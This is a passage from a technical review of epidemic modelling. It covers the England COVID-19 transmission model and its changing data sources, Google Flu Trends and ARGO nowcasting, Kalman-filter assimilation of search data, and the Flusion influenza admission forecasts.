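|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0.190 / 0.298 | 0.171 / 0.240 | 0.112 / 0.146 | 0.096 / 0.094 | 0.034 / 0.058 |
| Hospital admissions | 0.223 / 0.553 | 0.164 / 0.283 | 0.133 / 0.160 | 0.209 / 0.457 | 0.198 / 0.296 |
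| GP consultations | 0.460 / 0.785 | 0.468 / 0.771 | 0.637 / 1.000 | 0.332 / 0.364 | 0.908 / 1.000 |
| Deaths | 0.819 / 1.000 | 0.625 / 1.000 | 0.828 / 1.000 | 0.763 / 1.000 | 0.794 / 1.000 |

The paper highlights values below 0.15. By that standard, the intensive care data may conflict with the rest of the model at ages 15 and over, and the hospital data show a weaker sign of conflict at ages 15 to 44. (The paper's text attributes the weaker sign to GP consultations, but its results and later discussion point to hospital admissions.) A conventional check of fit had also raised mild concerns about the hospital data on intensive care admissions at ages 45 and over.

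The threshold of 0.15 is unusual, and there is little evidence for it. In two datasets simulated with no conflict, using a tenth of the real population, the lowest p-value was 0.172, but two datasets are few for estimating how often false alarms occur. The influenza analysis also made 20 comparisons without adjusting for their number, although both ways of combining p-values tend to err towards missing conflicts. Only the result for intensive care patients aged 65 and over would stand out by ordinary standards, and only on one of the two measures.

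If the conflict is real, its cause is still unknown. The intensive care data could be biased, or the conflict could come from applying one figure for all adults to several age groups. It could also come from the priors carried over from the second wave, when the risk of needing intensive care may have been different. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and Yang, Nott and Presanis advise examining the individual parts of the model before choosing a fix.

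## England's COVID-19 transmission model

The Cambridge statisticians and England's public health agency also built a transmission model, which they reran regularly during the COVID-19 epidemic. They had to replace or repair almost every data source in it between 2020 and 2023, so it is a good test of how an evidence synthesis performs when its data change.

The model began as a model of pandemic influenza. In *Bayesian modeling to unmask and predict influenza A/H1N1pdm dynamics in London*, Birrell, Ketsetzis and colleagues (2011) fitted an age-structured model of the 2009 pandemic to weekly consultations with general practitioners (GPs), swab tests, antibody samples and the first confirmed cases. The fitted model gave two infection waves of similar size, whereas surveillance in London had suggested one dominant peak in the summer. It also gave large changes in people's contacts and in their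 readiness to see a doctor. The researchers made projections as data accumulated, compared them with what followed, and report that they tracked the epidemic accurately. This tested the whole model in one city, and doesn't show how much any single data source contributed.

Public Health England (later the UK Health Security Agency) and the Cambridge group revived the model for COVID-19 in March 2020. SPI-M, the government's advisory group of epidemic modellers, combined the model's results with those of other teams.

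### The transmission equations

Birrell, Blake and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time nowcasting and forecasting of COVID-19 dynamics in England*, describe the version for the first wave. It covers seven regions and eight age groups, and moves people through an SEIR sequence in steps of half a day. For age group $a$ in one region, with $\delta$ for the half-day step,

$$\begin{aligned}
S_{k+1,a}&=S_{k,a}(1-\lambda_{k,a}\delta)\\
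E^1_{k+1,a}&=E^1_{k,a}\left(1-\tfrac{2\delta}{d_L}\right)+S_{k,a}\lambda_{k,a}\delta\\
E^2_{k+1,a}&=E^2_{k,a}\left(1-\tfrac{2\delta}{d_L}\right)+E^1_{k,a}\tfrac{2\delta}{d_L}\\
I^1_{k+1,a}&=I^1_{k,a}\left(1-\tfrac{2\delta}{d_I}\right)+E^2_{k,a}\tfrac{2\delta}{d_L}\\
I^2_{k+1,a}&=I^2_{k,a}\left(1-\tfrac{2\delta}{d_I}\right)+I^1_{k,a}\tfrac{2\delta}{d_I}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $d_L$ is the average time from infection to becoming infectious, and $d_I$ is the average infectious period. Each period has two stages because a single stage would make very short durations the most common.

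The rate $\lambda$ at which susceptible people become infected depends on how many infectious people there are in every age group:

$$\lambda_{k,a}=1-\prod_{a'}\left(1-b_{k,aa'}\right)^{I^1_{k,a'}+I^2_{k,a'}},\qquad b_{k,aa'}=\beta_k\,\frac{R_0}{R_0^*}\,M_{aa'}\,C_{k,aa'}$$

The product is the chance of not being infected by any infectious person, and $b$ is the chance that one infectious person of age $a'$ infects one susceptible person of age $a$. The value of $b$ depends on the contact matrix $C$, which gives the rate of contact between each pair of age groups, and on $M$, which adjusts for differences in susceptibility. The ratio $R_0/R_0^*$ scales the whole matrix so that the epidemic starts with reproduction number $R_0$. The last factor, $\beta$, allows transmission to drift for reasons not captured in the contact data.

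### Contact matrices from phones and time-use surveys

The contact matrices start from POLYMOD, a survey of social contacts published in 2008, which recorded where people met as well as how old they were. After the lockdown of 23 March 2020 those numbers were badly out of date. The modellers used a UK time-use survey to divide people's days among 18 activities, and then scaled the contacts from each activity week by week. The appendix to *Real-time modelling of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic in England 2020-2023* lists the data behind each one:

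| Activity | Level after 23 March 2020 |
|---|---|
| At home, in bed, alone | Unchanged |
| School | Attendance records |
| Work | Google data on workplaces |
| Transport | Google data on transit stations |
| Essential shopping | Google data on groceries and pharmacies |
| Parks | Google data on parks |
| Visits, holidays, other shopping, outdoor or unspecified exercise, anything unspecified | Google data on retail and recreation |
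| Bars and restaurants, culture, libraries, indoor exercise | Zero |

The Google figures came from Android phones and matched some types of contact only loosely. No source measured visits to other people's homes, so the modellers assumed that these fell in line with trips to shops and leisure venues. This assumption matters most for older people. POLYMOD participants aged 75 and over had 3.6 contacts a day at home, and household members could account for only 0.7 of them. The other 80% must have been visitors, so the model tied changes in most home contacts of the age group at greatest risk to phone users' shopping and leisure trips.

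The mobility data enter as a fixed input, but $\beta$ can partly make up for errors in them, because it can change each week:

$$\log\beta_w\sim N\left(\log\beta_{w-1},\,\sigma_\beta^2\right)$$

If people go back to work but keep their distance, the fit can lower $\beta$ to compensate, but only once the effect appears in the deaths or other data in the likelihood. Deaths occur nearly three weeks after infection on average. How best to build such behaviour changes into real-time models is still an open issue, according to *Mobility-driven synthetic contact matrices as a scalable solution* (2026).

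### A likelihood term for each source

The first-wave model had two likelihood terms, one for deaths and one for antibodies. For deaths, the model works out how many to expect from earlier infections:

$$\mu_{k,a}=\sum_{l=0}^{k}f_{k-l}\,p_{l,a}\,\Delta_{l,a},\qquad X_{k,a}\sim\text{NegBin}(\mu_{k,a},\eta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the number of new infections, $p$ is the share of infections that end in death, and $f$ is the distribution of the delay from infection to death. Recorded deaths $X$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $\mu(1+\eta)$, which allows more scatter than a Poisson distribution would.

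The antibody samples came from blood donors. If $n$ people give samples and $Y$ test positive, then

$$Y_{k,a}\sim\text{Bin}\left(n_{k,a},\;k_{\text{sens}}\left(1-\frac{S_{k,a}}{N_a}\right)+(1-k_{\text{spec}})\frac{S_{k,a}}{N_a}\right)$$

where $k_{\text{sens}}$ is the share of past infections that the test detects and $k_{\text{spec}}$ is the share of uninfected people it correctly clears. The first test detected about 75% of past infections and wrongly flagged about 1% of other people. If 8% of the population had been infected, about 6.9% of samples should have been positive.

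In Birrell, Blake and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time modelling of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic in England 2020-2023*, two more sources appear. Hospital admissions take the place of deaths and use the same formula, with $p$ as the share of infections that lead to admission. The other source is the COVID-19 Infection Survey of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which tested randomly chosen households whether or not anyone felt ill. Its term is

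$$\tilde Z_{k,a}\sim N\left(\nu_{k,a},\,\tilde\xi_{k,a}^2\right),\qquad \nu_{k,a}=\log\left(I^1_{k,a}+I^2_{k,a}+R^+_{k,a}\right)$$

where $\tilde Z$ is the survey's estimate of the log number of people who would test positive, $\tilde\xi$ is its standard deviation, and $R^+$ counts people who are no longer infectious but still test positive. (After vaccination began, the sum also runs over people with different numbers of doses.)

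The survey term uses estimates because the individual results could not leave a secure ONS computer system. The modellers fitted a smaller statistical model inside that system, reweighted the results to match the population, and exported only the estimates and their standard deviations. Successive estimates were strongly correlated, so the modellers used one every 14 days to avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly.

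### Estimates during the first wave

Before lockdown there was too little data for the full model. The South West had recorded only four deaths, so the modellers ignored age and divided England into London and everywhere else. Fitted to deaths up to 15 March, this simple version implied that a 64% cut in transmission would leave the reproduction number at about 1.2, so the epidemic would still grow. To be 95% sure of a decline, the cut would have to reach 81%. On 10 May, the modellers estimated that lockdown had cut transmission by 75%, and by 81% in London.

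Birrell and colleagues published estimates from three dates that spring, with 95% intervals:

| | 10 May | 3 June | 19 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number, England | 0.75 (0.72–0.77) | 0.99 (0.91–1.09) | 0.88 (0.79–1.01) |
| Daily infections, England | 11,400 (9,150–14,200) | 16,700 (10,700–25,300) | 4,260 (2,370–7,290) |
| Reproduction number, London | 0.40 (0.36–0.43) | 0.95 (0.72–1.20) | 0.87 (0.67–1.12) |
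| Daily infections, London | 24 (10–53) | 1,310 (247–4,670) | 837 (159–3,070) |
| Ever infected, England | 12% (9–15%) | 10% (9–11%) | 8% (8–9%) |
| Deaths per infection | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Much of the variation in this table comes from changes to the model. The share of people ever infected can't fall, yet the estimate dropped from 12% to 8%. London's infections would have had to double about every four days to climb from 24 to 1,310 by 3 June, but the 3 June analysis estimated London's reproduction number at slightly below 1.

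The 10 May version had no weekly $\beta$. After lockdown, its reproduction number could rise only if the Google and school data rose, and the modellers recognised that its estimates were too precise. When they added $\beta$ on 3 June, the intervals widened and the reproduction number rose by more than mobility could explain. By 19 June they had also let susceptibility differ for people over 75, because the earlier version had predicted too few deaths in that group.

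The 3 June estimate of the reproduction number for the North West was 1.01 (0.83–1.18), and Birrell and colleagues report that the apparent resurgence there led to a delay in reopening schools. On 19 June the estimate was 0.84 (0.69–1.02), and that day's results contributed to a decision to lower the national alert level.

Neither the 2021 paper nor the 2024 one scores the model's forecasts with WIS or coverage, although the team regularly projected deaths and hospital demand several weeks ahead. The 2024 paper describes eight-week projections that assumed no change in policy or behaviour, which makes scoring harder, since a projection can miss because the government acted on it. The nearest thing to a calibration record for the first wave is a comparison with outside estimates in the summer of 2020:

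| Period | Model | ONS survey | ZOE symptom app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily infections, around early July | 4,200 falling to 3,500 | 1,700 (700–3,700) | 1,470 |
| Daily infections, end of August | 2,400 (1,300–4,500) | 2,200 (1,100–3,800) | 1,980 |
| Ever infected, 19 June | 8% (8–9%) | 6.3% with antibodies (4.7–8.1%) | – |

In July the model's estimate was at least twice the survey's. Some gap was to be expected, because the survey left out care homes and the app counted only people with symptoms. By the end of August all three estimates were close. Fading antibodies may explain the gap in the last row.

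The model's early estimate of the starting reproduction number agreed less well with later results. In May 2020 the model estimated it at 2.6 (2.4–2.9) for England before lockdown. The 2024 reconstruction gave regional values between 3.4 and 5.4, all well above that interval.

### Why cases, admissions and deaths disagreed

Positive tests were far more plentiful than deaths and arrived sooner, but the modellers left them out of the likelihood because testing policy kept changing. Sherratt, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring surveillance data biases when estimating the reproduction number*, examined how much the choice of source mattered. They applied one renewal model separately to positive tests, hospital admissions and deaths in England from March to August 2020:

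$$I_t=R_t\sum_\tau w_\tau I_{t-\tau},\qquad D_t=\sum_\tau \xi_\tau I_{t-\tau}$$

Here $w$ is the distribution of time between one infection and the next, and the second equation converts infections $I$ to the expected number of reports $D$ after a delay $\xi$. The share of infections that a source records affects $R_t$ only if it changes over time, because a constant share cancels out.

The estimated date when the first wave began to decline depended on which of the three data sources was used. In the North East and Yorkshire, the reproduction number estimated from admissions fell below 1 on 1 April, while the estimate from positive tests did so on 22 April. On 23 May, the national estimates from tests and deaths were both 0.83. For the next 78 days, the estimate from tests was higher by an average of 14%.

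People under 50 made up 24% of positive tests in late March and 77% by late August, while older people still made up most hospital admissions. If infections were rising among the young and falling among the old, the trends in cases and admissions could both have been roughly accurate, each for a different age group. Suppose that 10,000 younger people and 2,000 older people catch the virus in one week, and that the next week infections rise by 20% among the younger group and fall by 20% among the older group. If testing finds 30% of infections at any age, cases rise from 3,600 to 4,080. If 0.5% of the younger group and 10% of the older group go to hospital, admissions fall from 250 to 220. Averaging the two trends would suggest little change, even though infections rose by 13% and hospital demand fell by 12%.

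Care homes may be another case. In the South East and South West, estimates from admissions and deaths rose in late April and early May while those from tests fell, at about the time care home deaths peaked. Residents were less likely than other people to get a community test. However, the rises were small. In the South West, the estimate from deaths went from 0.80 (0.72–0.88) to 0.84 (0.76–0.95), which could easily be noise.

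Testing explains part of the disagreement. Estimates from positive tests were most erratic in the Midlands and the North East and Yorkshire, where officials sent extra tests to local outbreaks. Wider community testing over the summer would also have found more mild infections in young people, even if the true age pattern of infections had stayed the same. Sherratt and colleagues also used one fixed delay for both tests and admissions, though the real delays probably differed from each other and changed over time. They say their method can't support strong causal conclusions.

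*Estimates of regional infectivity of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom* reports that different sources gave similar reproduction numbers after the initial peak, with no sign of systematic bias. This is partly compatible with the findings of Sherratt and colleagues, whose national estimates were also close together from mid-April until June.

They recommend publishing the estimates side by side, because pooling would hide the differences between groups and there is no clear basis for choosing the weights. This is sensible for a model that treats the population as one group. The Cambridge model has age groups and age-specific risks of severe illness, so it can fit both rising infections among the young and falling admissions among the old, but it requires many more assumptions.

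Modellers can also keep the case counts and correct them. In *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework*, Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) combined targeted test counts with REACT, another randomised survey. A bias parameter accounts for infected people being more likely than uninfected people to get a test, much like the parameter for household drug surveys in the hepatitis C model. They validated the results over seven months against REACT data they had held back, and found that their local reproduction numbers gave some indication of changes in cases one and two weeks ahead.

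### Replacing the sources

Deaths were the first data source to become too sparse. England recorded fewer than five on 19 August 2020, which left the model with almost no data to fit. The modellers added the ONS survey that autumn. The survey also gave far more information about young people, who rarely died of COVID-19, and let the model estimate eleven susceptibility parameters per region instead of three. The modellers also stopped assuming a constant risk of death and let it change about every 100 days, with each change phased in over 30 days.

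The antibodies detected by the first test faded, so people who had been infected began to test negative, and the model uses no samples from that test after 21 May 2020. A replacement test, introduced on 25 November, detected a longer-lasting antibody that infection produces and vaccination doesn't, so vaccination didn't spoil its samples as it had the later influenza samples. By March 2023 the replacement had supplied 216,243 samples.

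The model did not fit the new samples perfectly either, predicting more positives through most of 2021 than the blood service found. Birrell and colleagues suggest that blood donors were more likely than other people to get vaccinated, and so less likely to catch the virus. The timing supports this explanation, but the model has no parameter for this difference, and Birrell and colleagues did not use node-splitting to test whether the antibody data conflicted with the other sources.

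Deaths became unreliable again in April 2022, when free testing ended for most people. Hospitals kept testing, so the modellers switched to admissions, which they had to combine from two sources. The most complete hospital records appear only after a patient leaves or dies. Daily reports from hospitals arrive quickly, but they start on 19 March 2020 and don't quite match the complete records. The modellers used the complete records up to 5 May 2021, where the two sources agreed best, and the daily reports from then on. They counted only patients who tested positive within two days of admission, to leave out most infections caught in hospital.

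The appendix compares a version of the model that uses deaths with one that uses admissions. In the version with deaths, dropping all deaths after 1 April 2022 barely changed estimated infections, because the survey and antibody data largely determined the curve. Replacing deaths with admissions gave a similar history but a very different trend in the last six weeks. The version with deaths showed a continuing decline, while the version with admissions showed a reproduction number near 1. The modellers preferred admissions because testing policy had changed, which is a good reason but not evidence that the admissions version forecast better.

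Each addition made the model slower to fit. The original algorithm's running time grew with the square of the number of days of data, and by March 2023 the model covered 1,139 days and had 692 unknown parameters. By then the team had switched to an algorithm that used earlier steps to choose where to search next and updated the regions in parallel. They had to adjust this algorithm when it began to perform poorly in November 2021.

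### What the infection survey added

The survey is the only source on which Birrell and colleagues ran a full ablation. They reran each of the analyses from the end of March 2021, 2022 and 2023 with the whole survey, without its last eight weeks, and without the survey at all. They used the other data and prior assumptions as they stood at the time, and treated the full 2023 analysis as the gold standard.

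The estimated sizes of past infection peaks changed a lot from one year's analysis to the next when the survey was left out. The 2022 and 2023 analyses that included it agreed closely on every peak except the first, in spring 2020, which came before the survey began. The estimated size of that peak kept shrinking as later data arrived.

The closest thing to a forecasting test concerns the Omicron BA.2 wave in spring 2022. When the modellers ran the March 2022 analysis, hospital admissions had not yet peaked:

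| Analysis | Estimated peak in admissions |
|---|---|
| March 2023, full data | 1 April 2022 |
| March 2022, full survey | 7 April |
| March 2022, last eight weeks of survey removed | 9 April |
| March 2022, no survey | 11 April |

Including the survey therefore cut the error from ten days to six. This result is for one peak, and the comparison covers only peak dates, with no score for the whole forecast. For the infection peaks, the gold standard also tends to favour analyses that include the survey, because it includes the survey itself. The admissions peak is a fairer test because the 2023 model fitted recorded admissions well.

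All the versions fitted their data very well, with or without the survey. As with the influenza data for children, a good fit was little indication that the estimates of infections were unstable. Other modellers also came to depend on the survey. McCabe, Danelian and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring community transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in the United Kingdom*, used it to keep estimating reproduction numbers as the country scaled down its other surveillance. The survey ended in March 2023.

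### Choices that rested on judgement

Neither paper refits the COVID-19 model without the mobility data, which would directly test whether movement data help predict spread. The 2024 paper recalculates the reproduction number with contact patterns held at their starting values, and most of the fall at the first lockdown disappears. This doesn't show that the Google data account for the fall, because the calculation also holds fixed a set of multipliers that were estimated from deaths and other data and allowed to change at lockdown. A model without mobility data might have captured the same fall through changes in those multipliers or in $\beta$, and forecast just as well.

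The model relied mostly on assumptions about vaccination. It used records of doses by age, region and vaccine type, but took the protection from each dose from published studies and kept it fixed during fitting. It also assumed that vaccinated people who became infected were as infectious as anyone else, which Birrell and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. They set the protection to zero, reran the epidemic and estimated that vaccines had prevented 25.5 million infections and 751,000 hospital admissions by 1 October 2021. This estimate assumes that neither the government nor the public would have reacted to the much larger epidemic, and the team stopped producing it routinely once that assumption became too hard to believe.

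The model's boldest assumption concerned immunity to Omicron, which in December 2021 infected many people who had been immune to earlier variants. The modellers had assumed that immunity after infection lasted 534 days on average. To represent Omicron, they cut this average to five days for a five-day period, then raised it to 117 days. Under the model's equations, those five days make roughly 60% of people in the early part of their immune period fully susceptible again, and nearly 90% of those in the later part. In the fitted model, Omicron's initial growth therefore came from lost immunity rather than a more transmissible virus. Birrell and colleagues call the change in immunity ad hoc and note that a smaller change could have altered this result.

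The published intervals leave out all of this uncertainty. The model estimated that 98.6% of people in England had been infected by March 2023, with an interval of 98.5% to 98.7%. This narrow interval covers only the uncertainty that remains if the fixed assumptions, including the one about Omicron, are right.

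## US influenza: web searches, clinic visits and hospital admissions

Influenza forecasts in the United States have a much fuller record of scores than England's COVID-19 model because CDC has run a public forecasting challenge, now called FluSight, almost every winter since 2013–14. US forecasters first turned to other data sources because clinic data arrived one to three weeks late. Since 2021–22, CDC has asked for forecasts of hospital admissions, which pose a different problem because the record of admissions covers only a few seasons.

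### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate the share of clinic visits for influenza-like illness a week or two before CDC published it. The article *Social media* describes how it worked. Google's engineers used internet addresses to assign searches to states, and built a time series for each of 50 million common queries. They compared every series with CDC's clinic data, kept the 45 that matched best, and combined them into one variable:

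$$\text{logit}(P_t)=b_0+b_1\,\text{logit}(Q_t)+\text{error}$$

Here $P$ is the share of visits for influenza-like illness and $Q$ is the share of searches that used one of the 45 queries. Early reports put the system's agreement with CDC data at 97%.

Google Flu Trends estimates were too low during the 2009 pandemic and too high in the winter of 2012–13, according to *Evaluating Google, Twitter, and Wikipedia as Tools for Influenza Surveillance*. In September 2009, Google introduced a new version fitted with data from the start of the pandemic, described in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011). *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the estimates with ten years of surveillance data and found neither version reliable at city, regional or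 national level. Google revised the system again in 2013 and 2014, and closed it in August 2015.

A likely reason for the 2009 error is that some queries match flu data only because both are seasonal. In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) used a Google tool to find the 100 queries that best tracked clinic visits up to March 2009, which included "march vacation" and "basketball standings". Searches like these rise every winter, but they can't reveal a pandemic that begins in April. Google never released its raw data, so outsiders could not check how much its own 45 queries shared this weakness.

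The usual explanation for 2012–13 is that news coverage led healthy people to search for flu. People with other illnesses that cause similar symptoms made the same searches. If $b_1$ is 1, a doubling of searches raises an estimate of 3% of visits to 5.8%, whatever caused the doubling.

Yang and colleagues also blame the model's design. Its formula stayed fixed between revisions, even though CDC published new figures each week that would have exposed its errors. Because it combined all the queries into one variable, the model could not drop a query that had stopped tracking flu. It also did not use past clinic data, although last week's level is usually a good guide to this week's.

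### ARGO

Yang and colleagues designed ARGO, short for "autoregression with Google search data", to fix these problems. It combines a year of past clinic data with 100 separate search terms:

$$y_t=a_0+\sum_{k=1}^{52}a_k\,y_{t-k}+\sum_{q=1}^{100}c_q\,x_{q,t}+\text{error}$$

Here $y_t$ is the log-odds of the share of visits in week $t$, and $x_{q,t}$ is the logarithm of the search volume for term $q$ in the same week. The researchers refitted the model every week on the previous two years of data. That gives 104 weeks from which to estimate 152 coefficients, too few for ordinary regression, so they chose the coefficients that minimise

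$$\sum_t\left(y_t-\hat y_t\right)^2+\lambda\left(\sum_{k=1}^{52}|a_k|+\sum_{q=1}^{100}|c_q|\right)$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the fitted value. The second part penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero. ARGO kept an average of 14 search terms a week and often gave the spurious ones no weight.

ARGO's output is a nowcast, an estimate of the current week before CDC publishes its figure. Yang and colleagues tested it on data from March 2009 to July 2015. The table gives each method's root mean squared error, divided by the error from simply repeating the previous week's figure:

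| Period | Google Flu Trends | Three past weeks | Three past weeks + Google Flu Trends | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 2010–11 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2011–12 | 3.02 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| 2012–13 | 4.45 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| 2013–14 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 2014–15 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Whole period | 2.22 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

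Over the whole period, ARGO's error was 39% lower than the error from repeating last week's figure and 36% lower than the error from a regression on the three previous weeks. Google Flu Trends on its own did worse than repeating last week's figure, mainly because of its errors in 2011–12 and 2012–13.

The regressions in the two middle columns differ only in whether they include Google Flu Trends. Adding it cut the error by 29% in the 2009 pandemic and 24% in 2010–11, though the 2009 figure may overstate the benefit because Google had refitted its model to data from that period. In 2011–12 it raised the error by 31%, and over all six years it reduced the error by only 5%. An evaluation that ended in 2011 would have provided strong support for including the search data, but including them would then have raised the error in each of the next three winters.

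Yang and colleagues don't report a version of ARGO that drops only the search terms, and ARGO also differs from the three-week regression in its longer memory and its penalty. There is still some sign that searches contributed. The correlation between estimated and actual week-to-week changes was 0.76 for ARGO and 0.71 for Google Flu Trends, but only 0.39 for the three-week regression. Search data were fairly good at showing when the level of illness changed, even though they were often badly wrong about the level itself.

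Weekly refitting helped ARGO recover from errors. It underestimated the first week of the 2009 outbreak, then shifted weight from past clinic data to searches the following week. When searches surged in 2012–13, it missed the peak by one week, compared with about four weeks for Google Flu Trends. Limiting the clinic data to figures available at the time barely changed its accuracy.

Another test of search data, *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, found larger gains from Google Flu Trends than the ablation above. Its model constantly updated its estimate of how current flu levels relate to searches and past flu levels. Adding the search data cut the average error on new data by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on the length of the training period. This wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on how the modeller handles changes in that relationship.

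Santillana, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Combining Search, Social Media, and Traditional Data Sources to Improve Influenza Surveillance*, combined flu estimates from Google searches, Twitter posts, near-real-time hospital visit records and a system in which volunteers report their own symptoms. The combination was more accurate than the best single source. This result is useful to an agency choosing between one source and several, but the comparison does not isolate what Twitter, for example, adds to a model that already has hospital visit records.

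### Feeding searches into a simulation

A regression like ARGO doesn't track how many people are still susceptible, so it has no direct way to predict when an epidemic will peak. Jeffrey Shaman and colleagues at Columbia University instead used search data to correct a simulation of susceptible, infectious and recovered people as it ran. They multiplied the Google Flu Trends estimate by the share of laboratory samples that tested positive for influenza, which removes much of the illness caused by other viruses. They then fed the result into the model through an ensemble adjustment Kalman filter, a form of data assimilation that runs many simulations side by side.

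Each simulation has its own values for quantities such as the number of susceptible people and the reproduction number. Every week the filter compares the simulations' predictions with the new observation. If the predictions have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s_{\text{pred}}$, and the observation is $y$, then simulation $i$ moves from $x_i$ to

$$x_i^{\text{new}}=m+K(y-m)+\sqrt{1-K}\,(x_i-m)$$

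Here $K$ is the same weight as in the simplest form of data assimilation. The middle term moves the whole group toward the observation, and the last term draws the simulations closer together, because the group is now more certain. No observation measures the reproduction number directly, so the filter adjusts it according to how closely it varies with the predictions across the simulations:

$$z_i^{\text{new}}=z_i+\frac{\text{cov}(z,x)}{s_{\text{pred}}^2}\left(x_i^{\text{new}}-x_i\right)$$

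Suppose that three simulations predict that 2%, 3% and 4% of clinic visits this week will be for flu, with reproduction numbers of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. (Real systems use hundreds of simulations.) Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1. The search-based estimate is 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.75. Then $K$ is $1^2/(1^2+0.75^2)=0.64$, the mean rises to $3+0.64\times1.5=3.96$, and the spread shrinks by a factor of 0.6. Across the three simulations, one extra percentage point of visits goes with 0.1 on the reproduction number, so the filter raises each reproduction number by a tenth of the change in visits:

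| Simulation | Visits before | Visits after | Reproduction number before | Reproduction number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00% | 3.36% | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| B | 3.00% | 3.96% | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| C | 4.00% | 4.56% | 1.60 | 1.66 |

The simulations then run forward from these values until the next observation. If the search-based estimates were accurate, the forecast now has a better starting point and growth rate.

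If news coverage had inflated the searches and the true share was 3%, the update would have made an accurate prediction about a third too high. It would also have raised the reproduction number, so the error would grow over the following weeks. An error of 1.5 percentage points in the search data is realistic, since the figures in Yang and colleagues imply that Google Flu Trends was off by an average of 1.6 points in 2012–13. A modeller can guard against this by giving the search data a larger standard deviation. With a value of 2, the mean would rise only to 3.3%, but the filter would also respond slowly when the searches were correct.

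It is better to correct the search estimates before they enter the model. Kandula and Shaman did this in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (2019), using a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) with clinic and search data from the previous three weeks. They examined five flu seasons for which they had both the clinic figures CDC published at the time and the final values. The correction reduced the mean squared error of Google Flu Trends by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, which is equivalent to reductions of about 25% and 55% in root mean squared error, the measure used in the ARGO table. The corrected estimates were also closer to the final figures than CDC's preliminary ones.

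Kandula and Shaman then produced autoregressive forecasts one to four weeks ahead, with and without the corrected search estimates. Including the estimates lowered the mean squared error in every season and in all but two regions. The result supports using searches to fill in the latest weeks of clinic data, as *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* had done for CDC's first challenge. It is weaker evidence that searches are useful on their own, because the correction relied on recent clinic data.

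### Hospital admissions and Flusion

In 2021–22, CDC changed the challenge's target from clinic visits to weekly admissions of patients with confirmed influenza, which hospitals report to its National Healthcare Safety Network. Admissions are a more specific measure of flu and matter more to hospitals, but reporting began only in 2020, and the pandemic nearly eliminated flu for the first two winters. In the first season with the new target, only six of 23 models beat the baseline, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*.

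By autumn 2023, only one normal season of data was available for training. Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flusion*, therefore also trained on two older surveillance sources, FluSurv-NET and ILI+. FluSurv-NET records flu admissions at selected hospitals. ILI+ is ILINet's share of clinic visits for influenza-like illness multiplied by the share of flu tests that were positive.

Flusion's main component uses gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. It predicts how much a series will change:

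$$\text{target}=\tilde z_{d+h}-\tilde z_{d-1}$$

where $\tilde z$ is the rescaled series, $d$ is the week of the forecast and $h$ is the number of weeks ahead. The inputs include the week of the season, the distance from Christmas, and the recent level, slope and curvature of the series. The researchers put all three systems on a similar scale and treated each past week, in each place and each system, as another training example. A clinic series that rose in early December 2014 therefore helps to teach the model what usually follows such a rise, even though it doesn't count admissions.

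Flusion averages this component with a variant that omits the recent level from its inputs and with a simple autoregression fitted only to admissions. In the 2023–24 challenge it had the lowest weighted interval score (WIS) of any model, 17% below that of the FluSight ensemble, which takes the median of the submitted forecasts. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* scored the models on the logarithm of admissions instead and found that Flusion was the only one of 28 to beat the ensemble.

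Some of Flusion's forecasts were also wrong. In New York, Pennsylvania and Michigan, admissions peaked around Christmas and again in late February or early March, but in early February both Flusion and the ensemble predicted continued decline in all three states.

### More history or an earlier signal

Flusion used FluSurv-NET and clinic data from past seasons, which show how flu epidemics tend to develop. Current clinic visits might also warn of admissions to come, but Ray and colleagues left out all 2023–24 data from both systems, partly to avoid dealing with different reporting delays and revisions. Their results therefore do not test either system as a leading indicator.

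They measured the value of the extra history by refitting parts of the model with less data, using the admissions figures available on each forecast date:

| Model | Mean WIS | Relative WIS | 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flusion, as submitted | 29.6 | 0.610 | 96.7% |
| Gradient boosting, all three systems | 30.3 | 0.625 | 94.7% |
| Same, without corrections to the older systems | 29.1 | 0.600 | 94.0% |
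| Same, but each state trained separately | 37.8 | 0.780 | 89.1% |
| Gradient boosting, admissions only | 41.5 | 0.857 | 83.8% |
| Autoregression, admissions only | 39.5 | 0.815 | 91.7% |
| FluSight ensemble | 35.5 | 0.731 | 92.6% |
| Baseline | 48.5 | 1.000 | 88.8% |

Training on data from the older systems reduced the WIS of the gradient boosting model by 27%, from 41.5 to 30.3. Part of this gain arose because gradient boosting needs a lot of data, and with admissions alone it did worse than the much simpler autoregression. With the older data, its WIS was 23% lower than that of the autoregression, the best model in the table that used only admissions. Without the extra history, neither model would have beaten the ensemble.

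Pooling data across states mattered almost as much. WIS rose by 25% when the researchers trained a separate model for each state, still using all three systems. Both changes reduce the number of past epidemics available for training.

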